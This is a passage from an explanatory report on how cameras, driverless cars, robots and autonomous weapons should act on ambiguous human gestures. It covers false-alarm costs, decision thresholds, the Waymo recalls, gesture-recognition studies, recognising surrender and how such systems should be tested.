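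Taylor's experiment supports giving officers accurate details, since a correct description of the phone cut mistaken shootings from 28% to 6%. Sending them the picture is less certain to help. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot, which the resource officer forwarded to the police, and the officers still came with guns drawn. People who receive a picture with the words "person with a weapon" may see a weapon because they were told to expect one. No comparable experiment has tested passing on the software's confidence, and a figure such as 90% could do harm unless about 90% of alerts with that score turn out to be guns. Telling officers that fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts has needed the police would be more informative.

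Some evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people copied fewer of an AI system's mistakes when the design made them think first, for example by making them wait or commit to their own answer. People liked these designs least, so staff who can choose whether to use a system may avoid them.

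The best evidence for a graded response comes from ordinary policing. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, trained officers to use distance, cover and time instead of closing in at once, and introduced the training to different groups in random order. Engel and colleagues (2022) estimated that it reduced use of force by 28% and injuries to the public by 26%. The course was mainly about people in crisis who do not have guns, so it may be less useful to officers who believe that a student is armed. In November 2025 a second Omnilert alert, at nearby Parkville High School, was also false, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. That time, staff moved the students elsewhere.

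## How should a robot or vehicle act on an unclear gesture?

The people who received the Kenwood alert had a single picture and could learn more only by sending somebody. A robot or driverless car is already at the scene, so it can slow down, move to a better angle, ask a question or wait. But people also react to how it moves, which affects what happens.

Engineers cannot tell what a pedestrian's gesture meant just by checking what she did next, because the car's response affects what she does. Suppose a woman at the kerb lifts her hand as a driverless car approaches. She may be thanking it, telling it to go first, asking it to stop or pushing back her hair. If the car slows, she may take that as permission and step out, even if she had meant to wave it through. If it keeps its speed, she will stay where she is, and the recording will look as if she never wanted to cross.

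Slowing down helps even if the software never interprets the gesture correctly. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the car's cameras can record the person for longer, and a mistake does less harm.

### Pedestrians who wave, and pedestrians who only seem to

Pedestrians rarely gesture at drivers. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites earlier research that found explicit communication in only 2.7% of road crossings. Most of the time a car can rely on where people are and how fast they are walking, so a system can have an excellent overall safety record and still be poor at interpreting gestures.

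Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, studied why such mistakes happen. They started with 346 short dashcam clips of real streets, but a pedestrian gestured at the car in only 23. They added 23 clips in which someone looked at the car without gesturing and 23 in which nobody did either. In January 2025 they gave still frames from all 69 clips to GPT-4o, which labelled each clip 0 for no gesture towards the car, 1 for a clear one, or 0.5 for uncertain. They asked three times in different words and took the majority answer.

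GPT-4o was wrong or unsure on 21 of the 23 clips with a gesture. In 16 of those, the movement was small and quick, such as a hand raised at waist height, a short nod, or a wave by someone holding a shopping bag. One nod was so faint that the researcher could not find it even after watching the clip repeatedly. The other five gestures were easier to see, including a hand raised above the shoulder.

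The model was also wrong or unsure on 26 of the 46 clips without a gesture. Ordinary arm movements, such as holding a phone or adjusting a hat, misled it in only four cases. In 24 cases, its explanations mentioned that the person was near the car, facing it or walking across its path. So it mistook signs that someone was about to cross for signs that they were communicating. These explanations are weaker evidence than the answers, because a model's stated reason may have had nothing to do with its answer.

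Tran and colleagues counted "unsure" as a failure, which makes sense for a study of misrecognition. But for a moving car, "unsure" is often the right response to someone at the kerb, provided the car then slows down. Most of the model's errors on clips without a gesture were "unsure" answers. Missing a raised hand is worse, because nothing then prompts the car to slow down.

Bossen and colleagues ran a simpler test with worse results. One actor stood a metre or two from a camera, against a white wall, and made eight traffic gestures, including "stop", "reverse", "follow" and hailing a taxi. Three small models, chosen because they could run in a car without an internet connection, sorted the clips into nine categories. Their F1 scores were 0.14, 0.17 and 0.39, out of a maximum of 1. Descriptions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70 when sorted the same way.

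The two weakest models mostly gave one answer regardless of the gesture. One answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips and the other answered "hail" for 53. The best model confused "reverse" with "stop", as did one of the licensed drivers, who wrote that the actor pushing both palms forward seemed almost to be signalling to stop or slow down. Each clip was eight frames long, about a quarter of a second, which is too short to show a repeated pushing movement. The drivers also knew the title of each video, so their score of 0.70 probably overstates how well they read the gestures.

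This test used one actor, eight videos and no leading model, so it provides little evidence about the cars now on the road. It does show the kind of mistake to expect, which is treating every gesture as "stop". A car that does this will rarely hit the person gesturing, but it will also stay still when a firefighter tells it to back up.

### When an officer directs traffic

Police hand signals should be easier, because officers make large, deliberate movements and want drivers to understand them. In 2019 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, released a video of one of its vans at a junction where the traffic light had failed. The van stopped and waited for a police officer's signal to proceed, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019). Waymo chose which video to release, so this one shows that the software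 could follow an officer's signals, but not how often it did.

Seven years later Waymo recalled its whole fleet over the same situation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked either the car's view of the officer or the officer's path. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the regulator's notice, says the cars could fail to stay stopped after first stopping for an officer's signals. The recall covered 4,488 cars, and Waymo finished updating them on 6 November 2026.

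So the cars recognised the gesture and responded correctly, but failed afterwards. An order to stop remains in force when the officer lowers her arm or a van passes in front of her. A program that processes each few seconds of video separately could recognise every signal and still let the car drive off too early, because it would have no record of the order. Neither account explains the fault in Waymo's software, but tests of such a system should include video from after the gesture ends.

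Waymo had already had a similar problem with school buses, which signal with flashing red lights and a folding stop sign instead of a person's arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off before the lights had gone out. Waymo explained, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, that its software is also designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the way, the car could start moving again. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry because cars had kept passing stopped buses, mostly after the supposed fix.

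The worst known case of a car moving after it had stopped involved another company, Cruise. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the software had misjudged what had happened.

Regulators have also objected to autonomous cars that stay put when their software is unsure. NHTSA found a pattern of autonomous cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas now requires licences and emergency-response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). Waymo told California's utilities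 commission, the CPUC, that its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times at the peak of one power cut in the state. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The stops were not all at junctions, and a two-minute stop does little harm on a quiet street, but it can be serious if an ambulance is behind the car.

Police also direct traffic without gestures, for example by moving their cars. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside them and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars*). The state barred Waymo from its freeways that month, but the licensing department gave a different reason, repeated driving into active construction zones (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety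 Recalls On The Same Day*).

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when he first saw police weaving across a California freeway with their lights on. He slowed down and stayed behind them because they obviously did not want him to race them. He also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Measures of gesture recognition do not cover this question, because the movement is the same whoever makes it.

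One option is for a car to treat "stop" and "go" gestures differently. It can obey "stop" from almost anyone, since a child or a passer-by may have seen a danger that the car has not detected. It should obey "go" only if the person appears to have authority and its own sensors show that the way is clear. The drawback is that anybody can then block the car. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car would not move while they were there.

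### Robots that keep their distance without judging intent

Factories have long had a way to avoid the question. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025, and brought into it the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace that it had published separately in 2016. One of the permitted methods is speed-and-separation monitoring. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows or stops before that person could reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

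distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowance

The reaction time is how long the sensors and controller take to respond, and the allowance covers measurement errors and an outstretched arm. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the rules set it at 1.6 metres per second, straight towards the robot. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second might take 0.1 seconds to react, then another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. In those 0.5 seconds the person walks 0.8 metres, and the robot travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake. With the 0.2 metres of braking and an allowance of 0.3 metres, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres.

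The calculation does not include the person's intent. The robot responds in the same way to any worker within 1.4 metres, whether they are running to hit it, tripping or coming over to wave at a colleague. It also does not need to distinguish an open palm meant as a greeting from one meant as an order to halt, which Kim and colleagues found very hard for their models. The method will stop the robot for many harmless people, which is acceptable because each stop delays production by only a few seconds.

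Home robots can use this method only in part, because they have to touch people to hand them a cup or help them out of a chair. The factory standard also limits the force and pressure of contact for each part of the body. A robot that cannot push hard enough to hurt anyone has less need to predict what people will do. But a robot within these limits can still injure someone if it is carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil.

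Stopping suddenly can be dangerous. A crane that halts abruptly sets its load swinging. A two-legged robot such as the Unitree G1 balances by constantly moving its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The safe response for these machines, such as lowering the load or sitting down, takes longer, so the software has to start it earlier and on weaker evidence.

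Stopping also does nothing for a person who needs help. If a patient in a care home waves at a robot because she has chest pains, a robot that keeps its distance and waits avoids hurting her but leaves her without a doctor. GPT-4o often made a similar mistake with the phone-call gesture in *SafeGesture*. A care robot therefore also needs a simple way to offer help, such as asking whether she is all right and calling a nurse if she does not answer.

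People may also disable the safeguards on a machine that stops too often. In 2006 a federation of German accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some permanently. Workers do this when a safeguard keeps getting in their way. In a home nobody inspects the robot, so an owner who is tired of it freezing whenever the children wave their arms may cover its sensor with tape.

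### Asking, signalling and watching the response

A robot that has time can act to find out more. *Reducing errors in object-fetching interactions through social feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that fetches items people ask for and point towards. Pointing is imprecise, and similar objects may lie close together, so the robot keeps a probability for each item and updates it with every word and gesture. At each moment it can wait, pick up an item, or point to one and ask if it is the right one. Asking takes time, so the robot asks only when the answer is likely to be worth the delay.

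Suppose the person's pointing makes the red mug 60% likely and the blue one 40%. The robot points to the red mug and asks, and it gets the right answer 95% of the time. After a "yes", the chance that she wants the red mug is:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 97%

One question gives the robot much more information than a longer look at her arm would. In a study with 16 people, the robot was 2.17 seconds faster than an existing method, a saving of 25%, and 2.1% more accurate. The gain is modest, and the situation was friendly because the person wanted the robot to understand, knew it might ask, and would lose nothing if it brought the wrong mug.

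A machine can also learn about a person by moving and watching the response. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated car to edge towards another driver's lane. An attentive driver makes room or closes the gap, while a distracted one does neither. This revealed more about the driver than passive watching did, both in simulation and when real people drove. On a real road, though, the same move is a small threat, and nobody should test a pedestrian's attention by driving at her.

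Gentler signals avoid this problem. A car can brake early and visibly, so that a pedestrian sees from a distance that it is giving way. A delivery robot can turn aside and wait to see whether a person who raised a hand comes towards it or walks on. If the person comes no closer after the robot has moved back a few metres, the robot no longer needs to know what the gesture meant.

The more serious objection is that a frightened or foreign person may not respond as expected. Suppose a security robot asks someone to step back, and 90% of harmless people who understand the request comply, compared with 30% of those who mean harm. Staying put then multiplies the odds that a person is hostile by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. But suppose only 30% comply among harmless people who are deaf, do not speak the language or have frozen in fear. For them the ratio is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, so staying put does not change the odds.

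If the designers tested the robot only on volunteers who understood it, they would use the ratio of 7 for everyone. The question would then make things worse for people the robot misjudges, because they would have failed a test as well as raised an arm. The same problem arises when police treat people's reactions to being stopped as evidence, except that here the robot's own question creates the evidence.

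A better design gives harmless people several ways to answer. The robot can repeat the request in other languages, show it as a picture, and allow time for a response. It can count a clear answer as reassuring, but treat silence as no evidence either way and pass the case to a person. Ignoring silence loses some information about people who really are hostile, but it leaves the robot with no less information than if it had never asked.

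### Armed machines and the recognition of surrender

In war, a gesture can decide whether it is lawful to kill someone. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The ban covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering, so an attacker who misses a surrender because of poor eyesight or a poor camera is not automatically excused.

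Surrender is unusual among the cases in this report because the person wants the other side to read their intention correctly. Raised hands are an emblem that soldiers in most armies know. But surrender has no fixed signal. Someone may instead wave a shirt, drop a rifle or lie down, and some are too badly wounded to lift an arm. A soldier may also raise his hands as a trick. The Protocol bans this as perfidy, but the ban does not help an observer spot it.

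In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. Soldiers cannot call back an artillery shell if the target surrenders while the shell is in the air, and few people think this alone makes artillery unlawful. Sparrow argued that the same tolerance could extend to an autonomous weapon that leaves little time to surrender between launch and impact. Weapons that search for targets over long periods are different, because people have time to surrender and the weapon will attack them anyway. Sparrow expected these weapons to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

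People have been surrendering to machines for decades. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on an island off Kuwait surrendered to a small drone launched from a US battleship. In 2022, Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. The *Wall Street Journal* described a case near Bakhmut in 2023 in which a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to the drone above him. The Ukrainian crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to their lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present.

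In each of these cases, a person watched the video and chose what the machine did next. The cases show that someone can surrender to a machine when a human interprets the gesture, but not that software could interpret it. The crew near Bakhmut also handled an unclear gesture as a good robot should. They held their fire, sent a message that the soldier could answer by walking, and watched to see whether he followed.

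Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people are unreliable too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers do break those laws. Between late August 2024 and early February 2025, United Nations monitors recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers by Russian forces. But those killers generally knew that their victims had surrendered. Even a machine that obeyed every rule would need to recognise a surrender before it could respect it, so Arkin's argument depends on solving the problem that Sparrow raised.

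Base rates make this harder on a battlefield, where most of the soldiers a weapon meets may be fighting, whereas almost everyone in a railway station is harmless. Suppose a machine meets 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom are trying to surrender. If it attacked all 1,000, its decisions would be correct 98% of the time, but it would kill everyone who was trying to surrender. A machine that recognised 95% of surrenders would still kill one of the 20. If it also mistook 5% of the other 980 for people surrendering, it would spare 49 soldiers who were still fighting and 19 who were surrendering. Commanders would see that most of the soldiers it spared were still dangerous, and would be tempted to make it hold fire less often.

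Mistaking a harmless person for a threat also becomes the worse error when the system itself can shoot. When a camera system or factory robot makes this mistake, it usually wastes a minute, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. When an armed system makes it, someone is killed, and no reviewer can reverse the decision afterwards. The armed system therefore needs far stronger evidence before acting. How much stronger depends on how the harm of shooting a harmless person compares with the harm of missing a real threat.

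Missing a real threat may do less harm when a robot faces it than when a human soldier does. A soldier who hesitates over an ambiguous movement may die, so the law and most people make some allowance for soldiers who fire in doubt. If an unattended robot hesitates, the only loss may be the robot itself. The usual excuse for firing in doubt therefore doesn't apply, except where the robot is guarding people who would be hurt if it waited.

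## How should training and testing count the cost of a false alarm?

A simple formula calculates how much evidence a system needs before it acts, based on the harm each kind of mistake would do. It applies to a camera that alerts a guard as well as to an armed robot.

### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a threat. Acting is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of acting against a harmless person. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the person is a threat, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

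*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a slightly more general version and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, so people only have to decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, without putting a price on an attack.

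Suppose, with invented numbers, that a miss costs 1,000. If the response is for a guard to look at the picture again, which costs 1, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the response is an armed stop, which costs 250, the threshold is 250 / 1,250, or 20%. One detector therefore needs a different threshold for each response.

The table applies both thresholds to the earlier example of a million travellers, after one, two and three independent checks.

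| Probability that the person is hostile | Second look (threshold 0.1%) | Armed stop (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | just below | no |
| 7.5% | yes | no |
| 88% | yes | yes |

Adding up the costs gives the same answers. Looking again at the 10,000 harmless travellers flagged by one check would cost about 10,000, and catching the nine hostile ones would save 9,000. A second look would therefore be worthwhile if it cost slightly less. Armed stops of everyone still flagged after two checks would cost about 25,000 for the 100 or so harmless people and save about 8,100 by catching hostile ones. The 0.09% chance that a traveller flagged by one check is hostile is an average, so a guard could still usefully check those with the highest scores.

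Buyers can use the same rule to work out how good a detector has to be. Before any alarm, the odds that a traveller is hostile are about 1 to 100,000. A second look requires odds of 1 to 1,000, and so a likelihood ratio of 100, which is slightly more than the detector's 90. An armed stop requires odds of 1 to 4, and so a likelihood ratio of 25,000.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. His example is a bank loan dataset that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. A security analyst could make a similar mistake by assigning a cost of 1,000 to each missed attack and a credit of 1,000 to each prevented one. This counts the same attack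 twice and would lower the threshold for an armed stop from 20% to 11%.

C_miss should also include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If officers would arrive in time to stop only half of the attacks, C_miss falls from 1,000 to 500, and the threshold for an armed stop rises to 33%.

### Putting costs into training

The training loss described earlier treats a missed fight and a false alarm as equally bad. Engineers can change this by multiplying the part for violent clips by a weight *w*:

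loss = −*w* × *y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

For an armed stop, *w* would be 1,000 / 250 = 4. A network trained this way gives a score of 0.5 to a clip whose true probability of violence is 20%, so the operator can set the alarm threshold at 0.5.

Elkan proves that removing harmless examples should have the same effect. Engineers would keep a quarter of the harmless clips to get a threshold of 20%, and one in a thousand to get 0.1%. But this would remove most of the clips of people waving and hugging, which the network needs to tell such people from attackers. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities and applying the costs afterwards. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) notes that applying the costs afterwards generally gives the same result as building them into the training.

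Applying the costs after training also lets operators use one network for every response. A weighted network has a single cost ratio built in, so engineers would have to retrain or correct it if the operator started calling the police instead of a guard. The weights may also have little effect on a large network, because if it classifies every training clip correctly and confidently, its loss is close to zero whatever the weights.

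For this approach to work, the probabilities have to be right for the place where the system operates. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting them to a new base rate, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds in use = odds from the score × (odds of a threat in use / odds of a threat in training)

Suppose half of the training clips showed violence, and the system now watches the locked depot, where one person in 50 is there to cause damage. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix but 9 to 49 at the depot, a probability of about 16%. Although the original score is far above the 20% threshold, the corrected probability is below it. A guard should take a second look, but the operator should not send armed officers.

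This correction assumes that only the proportion of threats has changed, and that the harmless training clips resemble the harmless events the camera will see. If those clips show people walking but the station is full of people hugging, the formula will still give a precise number, but it will be wrong.

Engineers can also check the probabilities against what happened. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 16% of the cases it scores at 16% turn out to be threats. To test this, engineers group past cases by score, count the real threats in each group and adjust the scores to match. There are rarely enough real attacks to do this, so in practice they have to use staged attacks or more common events, such as fights. A calibrated system may still be unable to tell threats from harmless people. If it gave every traveller in the example a probability of 0.001%, it would be perfectly calibrated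 but would never find a threat.

These methods mostly change the point at which the system raises an alarm, and do little to change how it ranks clips by danger. Hard negatives can change the ranking, because they train the network to score a wave below a punch. They cannot help when the harmless and hostile movements look the same, as when someone reaches into a coat. Adding many of them also distorts the network's probabilities. If half of the harmless training clips show raised arms, but only one in a hundred harmless passengers raises their arms, the network will underestimate the danger of raised arms. Engineers then have to correct the scores using footage with a realistic mix of gestures.

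### Giving the system a third option

A system that can abstain has a third option, with its own cost. Suppose it can pass the picture to a guard at a cost of 1, and the guard always judges correctly and in time. Ignoring the person is then best only when the probability of a threat is below 0.1%, and an immediate armed stop is best only when it is above 99.6%. Anywhere in between, including at 88%, it is better to have the guard look first.

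Suppose instead that the check takes time, and 30% of attacks succeed during the wait. Abstaining until the check is done is then best when the probability of an attack is between about 0.14% and 45%. So the 20% threshold for an armed stop is right only if the alternative is to do nothing. When the check is available, the threshold rises to about 45%, even though the check is slow.

Designers cannot rely on a model to abstain. When verifying was the correct answer in Kim and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL chose to intervene 91.9% of the time, and LLaVA-NeXT called for an immediate stop 88.8% of the time. Designers can instead send every case between the two thresholds to a person. But more cases make each check worse, because a guard with 500 clips to review will look at each one less carefully.

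### Who decides what a false alarm costs

The calculations need only one ratio, but people disagree about what it should be. The operator usually chooses it but bears only part of the cost. Suppose an armed stop costs 250, of which 5 is police time and 245 is harm to the person stopped. A police force that counted only its own costs would set the threshold at 5 / 1,005, or 0.5%, instead of 20%. Operators also get the blame for a missed attack, which gives them another reason to set the threshold low.

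A school board or city council could decide in public how many false alarms count as much as one miss, after hearing from the people the system watches. Publishing that one miss counts as much as four armed stops would not reveal which movements the software detects, though security staff may object that it would help attackers.

The ratio may also differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, wrongly approving a payment costs the bank the whole amount, so the bank may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) summarises a paper he wrote with Bianca Zadrozny, which treats such costs as unknowns that must be estimated, like the probabilities.

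An armed stop is more dangerous for a deaf person who cannot hear the officers' orders, and the tenth stop in a month probably does more harm than the first. But a system that adjusted the cost to each person would need to know who was deaf and whom the police had stopped before, which would require much more surveillance. It would be simpler to use one cost for everyone, set high enough for the people a stop would hurt most.

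Another problem with adding up costs is that the total, like the false-alarm rate, does not show whether the stops fall on many people or a few. It could be low even if nearly all the false alarms concerned Black passengers. A separate limit on false alarms for each person or group would prevent this. But if the software is worse at judging one group, raising the threshold to bring that group's false alarms down to the average would mean missing more threats in that group. Better training examples could avoid this trade-off where the problem is a lack of data.

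Some people reject this kind of trade altogether. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio sets the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%. But he was writing about criminal punishment. A stop is usually milder and may prevent a crime.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that small harms to many people do not add up to outweigh a serious harm to one. On this view, the guard should look again at all 10,000 flagged travellers, because a second look is far less bad for any of them than being killed. Adding up the invented costs gave the opposite answer by a small margin. But Scanlon's argument offers little support for armed stops at 7.5%, because being held at gunpoint is a serious harm, and more than nine in ten of the people stopped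 would be harmless.

### Can one missed attack outweigh any number of stops?

Station managers evidently limit what they will do to prevent an attack, since they let people walk through without stopping them all. Security officials can argue that no number of stops is too many, because a bomb may kill dozens of people and a stop lasts a few minutes. Taken literally, this makes the cost of a miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the police would have to stop everyone and would not need a detector.

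A more reasonable version of the argument gives a miss a very large cost. If a miss costs 1,000,000 and an armed stop still costs 250, the threshold falls to 0.025%. It would then be worth making armed stops of all 10,000 travellers flagged by a single check, since 0.09% of them are hostile. The argument works for some numbers, but it depends heavily on a base rate that nobody knows. If one traveller in a million were hostile instead of ten, a flagged traveller would have about a 0.009% chance of being hostile, well below the threshold. The argument also assumes that a stop prevents the attack, although the police would probably release someone who had a plan but was carrying nothing.

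False alarms also cause misses. During the Cannes film festival, officers left 31% of the system's alerts unanswered. If one alert at random had concerned a real gun, there would have been a 31% chance that nobody dealt with it. Officers busy with 10,000 armed stops also cannot respond to anything else. So even someone who cared only about preventing attacks would have to limit false alarms. The security argument for a very low threshold is much stronger for second looks, because they take little effort, as long as there are enough guards to do them.

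Officials can also point to deterrence, because attackers who stay away never set off an alert. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the Granite School District in Utah called its walk-through weapon scanners an "effective deterrent" and said fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. The district paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners. The timing alone does not show that the scanners caused the drop in weapons. If the sight of the scanners deterred students, the district could lower the scanners' sensitivity to reduce false alarms without losing that benefit.

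### A fixed limit on false alarms

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson offered a way to avoid the argument about costs. The designer sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then looks for the method that catches the most threats within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best method is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios.

A regulator can enforce such a limit without knowing the base rate or deciding how bad an attack would be, and an operator cannot avoid it by claiming that attacks are infinitely bad. But choosing the limit still involves weighing missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose that, at the limit, the system flags people only if their movements are at least 20 times as common among attackers as among others. If one person in 100,000 is an attacker, the operator is treating one missed attack as being as bad as about 5,000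 false alarms, perhaps without knowing it.

A low false-alarm rate can also affect many people, since a limit of 0.1% allows 1,000 false alarms per million travellers. The rate stays the same where threats are rare, so a quiet village station could raise as many false alarms per passenger as a likely target. A limit on the number of stops per month would be easier for the public to understand and for an inspector to check. It makes most sense for armed responses, where people disagree most about the costs. For second looks, the number of staff already sets a limit.

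### Testing with the costs written in

The Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes a British government test, i-LIDS, that gave different weights to misses and false alarms depending on how buyers would use a system. For most of the situations tested, such as abandoned bags and people in a closed area between two fences, each dataset had about 24 hours of video. Some events were acted. Developers could buy two of the three datasets for each situation, and the government kept the third for its own tests so that nobody could adjust a system to it.

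The guide defined each alarm in advance. An object counted as abandoned if the person who put it down had left the area more than 60 seconds earlier and had not come back. The software then had ten seconds to report it. The organisers combined hit rate and precision into one score:

score = (1 + α) × hit rate × precision / (hit rate + α × precision)

A larger α gives the hit rate more weight. For abandoned bags, α was 0.35 for systems that alert an operator immediately and 35 for systems that only trigger a recording for someone to watch later, when a false alarm matters much less. The table compares two invented systems.

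| | Hit rate | Precision | Score for live alerts | Score for recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.51 |

System B is clearly better for live alerts and System A for recording, so a single ranking would mislead one of the two buyers.

Precision measured in such a test applies only where events are as common as they were in the test. Suppose a day of video contains 100 staged events, and a system detects 90 of them and raises ten false alarms, so its precision is 90%. At a station with one real event a year and the same ten false alarms a day, about one alert in 4,000 would be correct. Testers should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, and calculate precision from those rates and the best estimate of the real base rate.

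### What a test of gesture alarms needs

The harmless examples should come from the place where the system will be used. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a detector that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), it often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and the school switched it off. The manufacturer said the school was a test site, not a customer using a finished product. The trial let the school find the problem before relying on the detector. A similar trial for gestures would have to include the school run, a football crowd and a wet day with umbrellas.

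False alarms per camera per day are easier to interpret than a percentage. At Hansaplatz in Hamburg, the software raised about 4.8 alerts per camera per day that did not concern the police. At that rate, SNCF's 70,000 cameras would produce about 335,000 such alerts a day.

Testers should also report results by group, because a low average can hide a high false-alarm rate in a small group. If the rate is 0.5% for most passengers and 20% for a group that makes up 1% of them, the overall rate is only about 0.7%.

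Comparing the software with a guess made without the image shows whether the software uses the gesture at all. For a station, the guess could use only the camera's location and the time of day. The result depends on which guess is used. Kim and colleagues also asked their models to choose an action from the description of the setting alone, and seeing the photograph raised accuracy by 11.2 to 30.2 percentage points. So the models did use the photographs, even though the answer sheet described earlier scored higher than all of them.

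The test should cover everyone who handles an alert, including reviewers, dispatchers and officers. Kenwood's reviewers rejected the false alarm, so a test of the reviewers alone would have counted it as a success. Testers could insert recorded clips into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, as airports do with artificial weapons on baggage X-rays. They would then measure how many harmless people the staff would have stopped and whether a cancellation reached everyone in time. Officers would have to know about the exercise before anyone could send them out.

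### Why accuracy and ROC curves mislead

Hempfield had hoped for 95% accuracy. If 2,000 students walked past a detector each morning and it classified 95% of the harmless ones correctly, it would still flag about 100 of them. A system that almost never raises an alarm also scores well on overall accuracy, like the guard in the traveller example who assumed everyone was harmless.

Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC from the bottle experiments, is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, a detector can have an excellent AUC and still be useless when threats are rare.

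Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 1% of harmless travellers, perhaps because they carry long umbrellas. All ten hostile travellers come next, followed by everyone else. Its AUC is 0.99, which would normally count as outstanding, but it cannot catch any hostile travellers without flagging about 10,000 harmless ones. Another detector gives its highest scores to five of the hostile travellers and ranks everyone else at random. Its AUC is only 0.75, but it can catch those five without a false alarm.

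For rare events, only the far left of the ROC curve matters, where the false-alarm rate is very low. Testers should report the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the operator can accept. Curves that plot precision against hit rate are more informative than ROC curves, but only after testers correct them for the real base rate.

### How many harmless cases are enough

It takes a very large test to show that a false-alarm rate is as low as the traveller example required, about nine in a million. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × *f* is about 3. So if a test of *n* cases produces no false alarms, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

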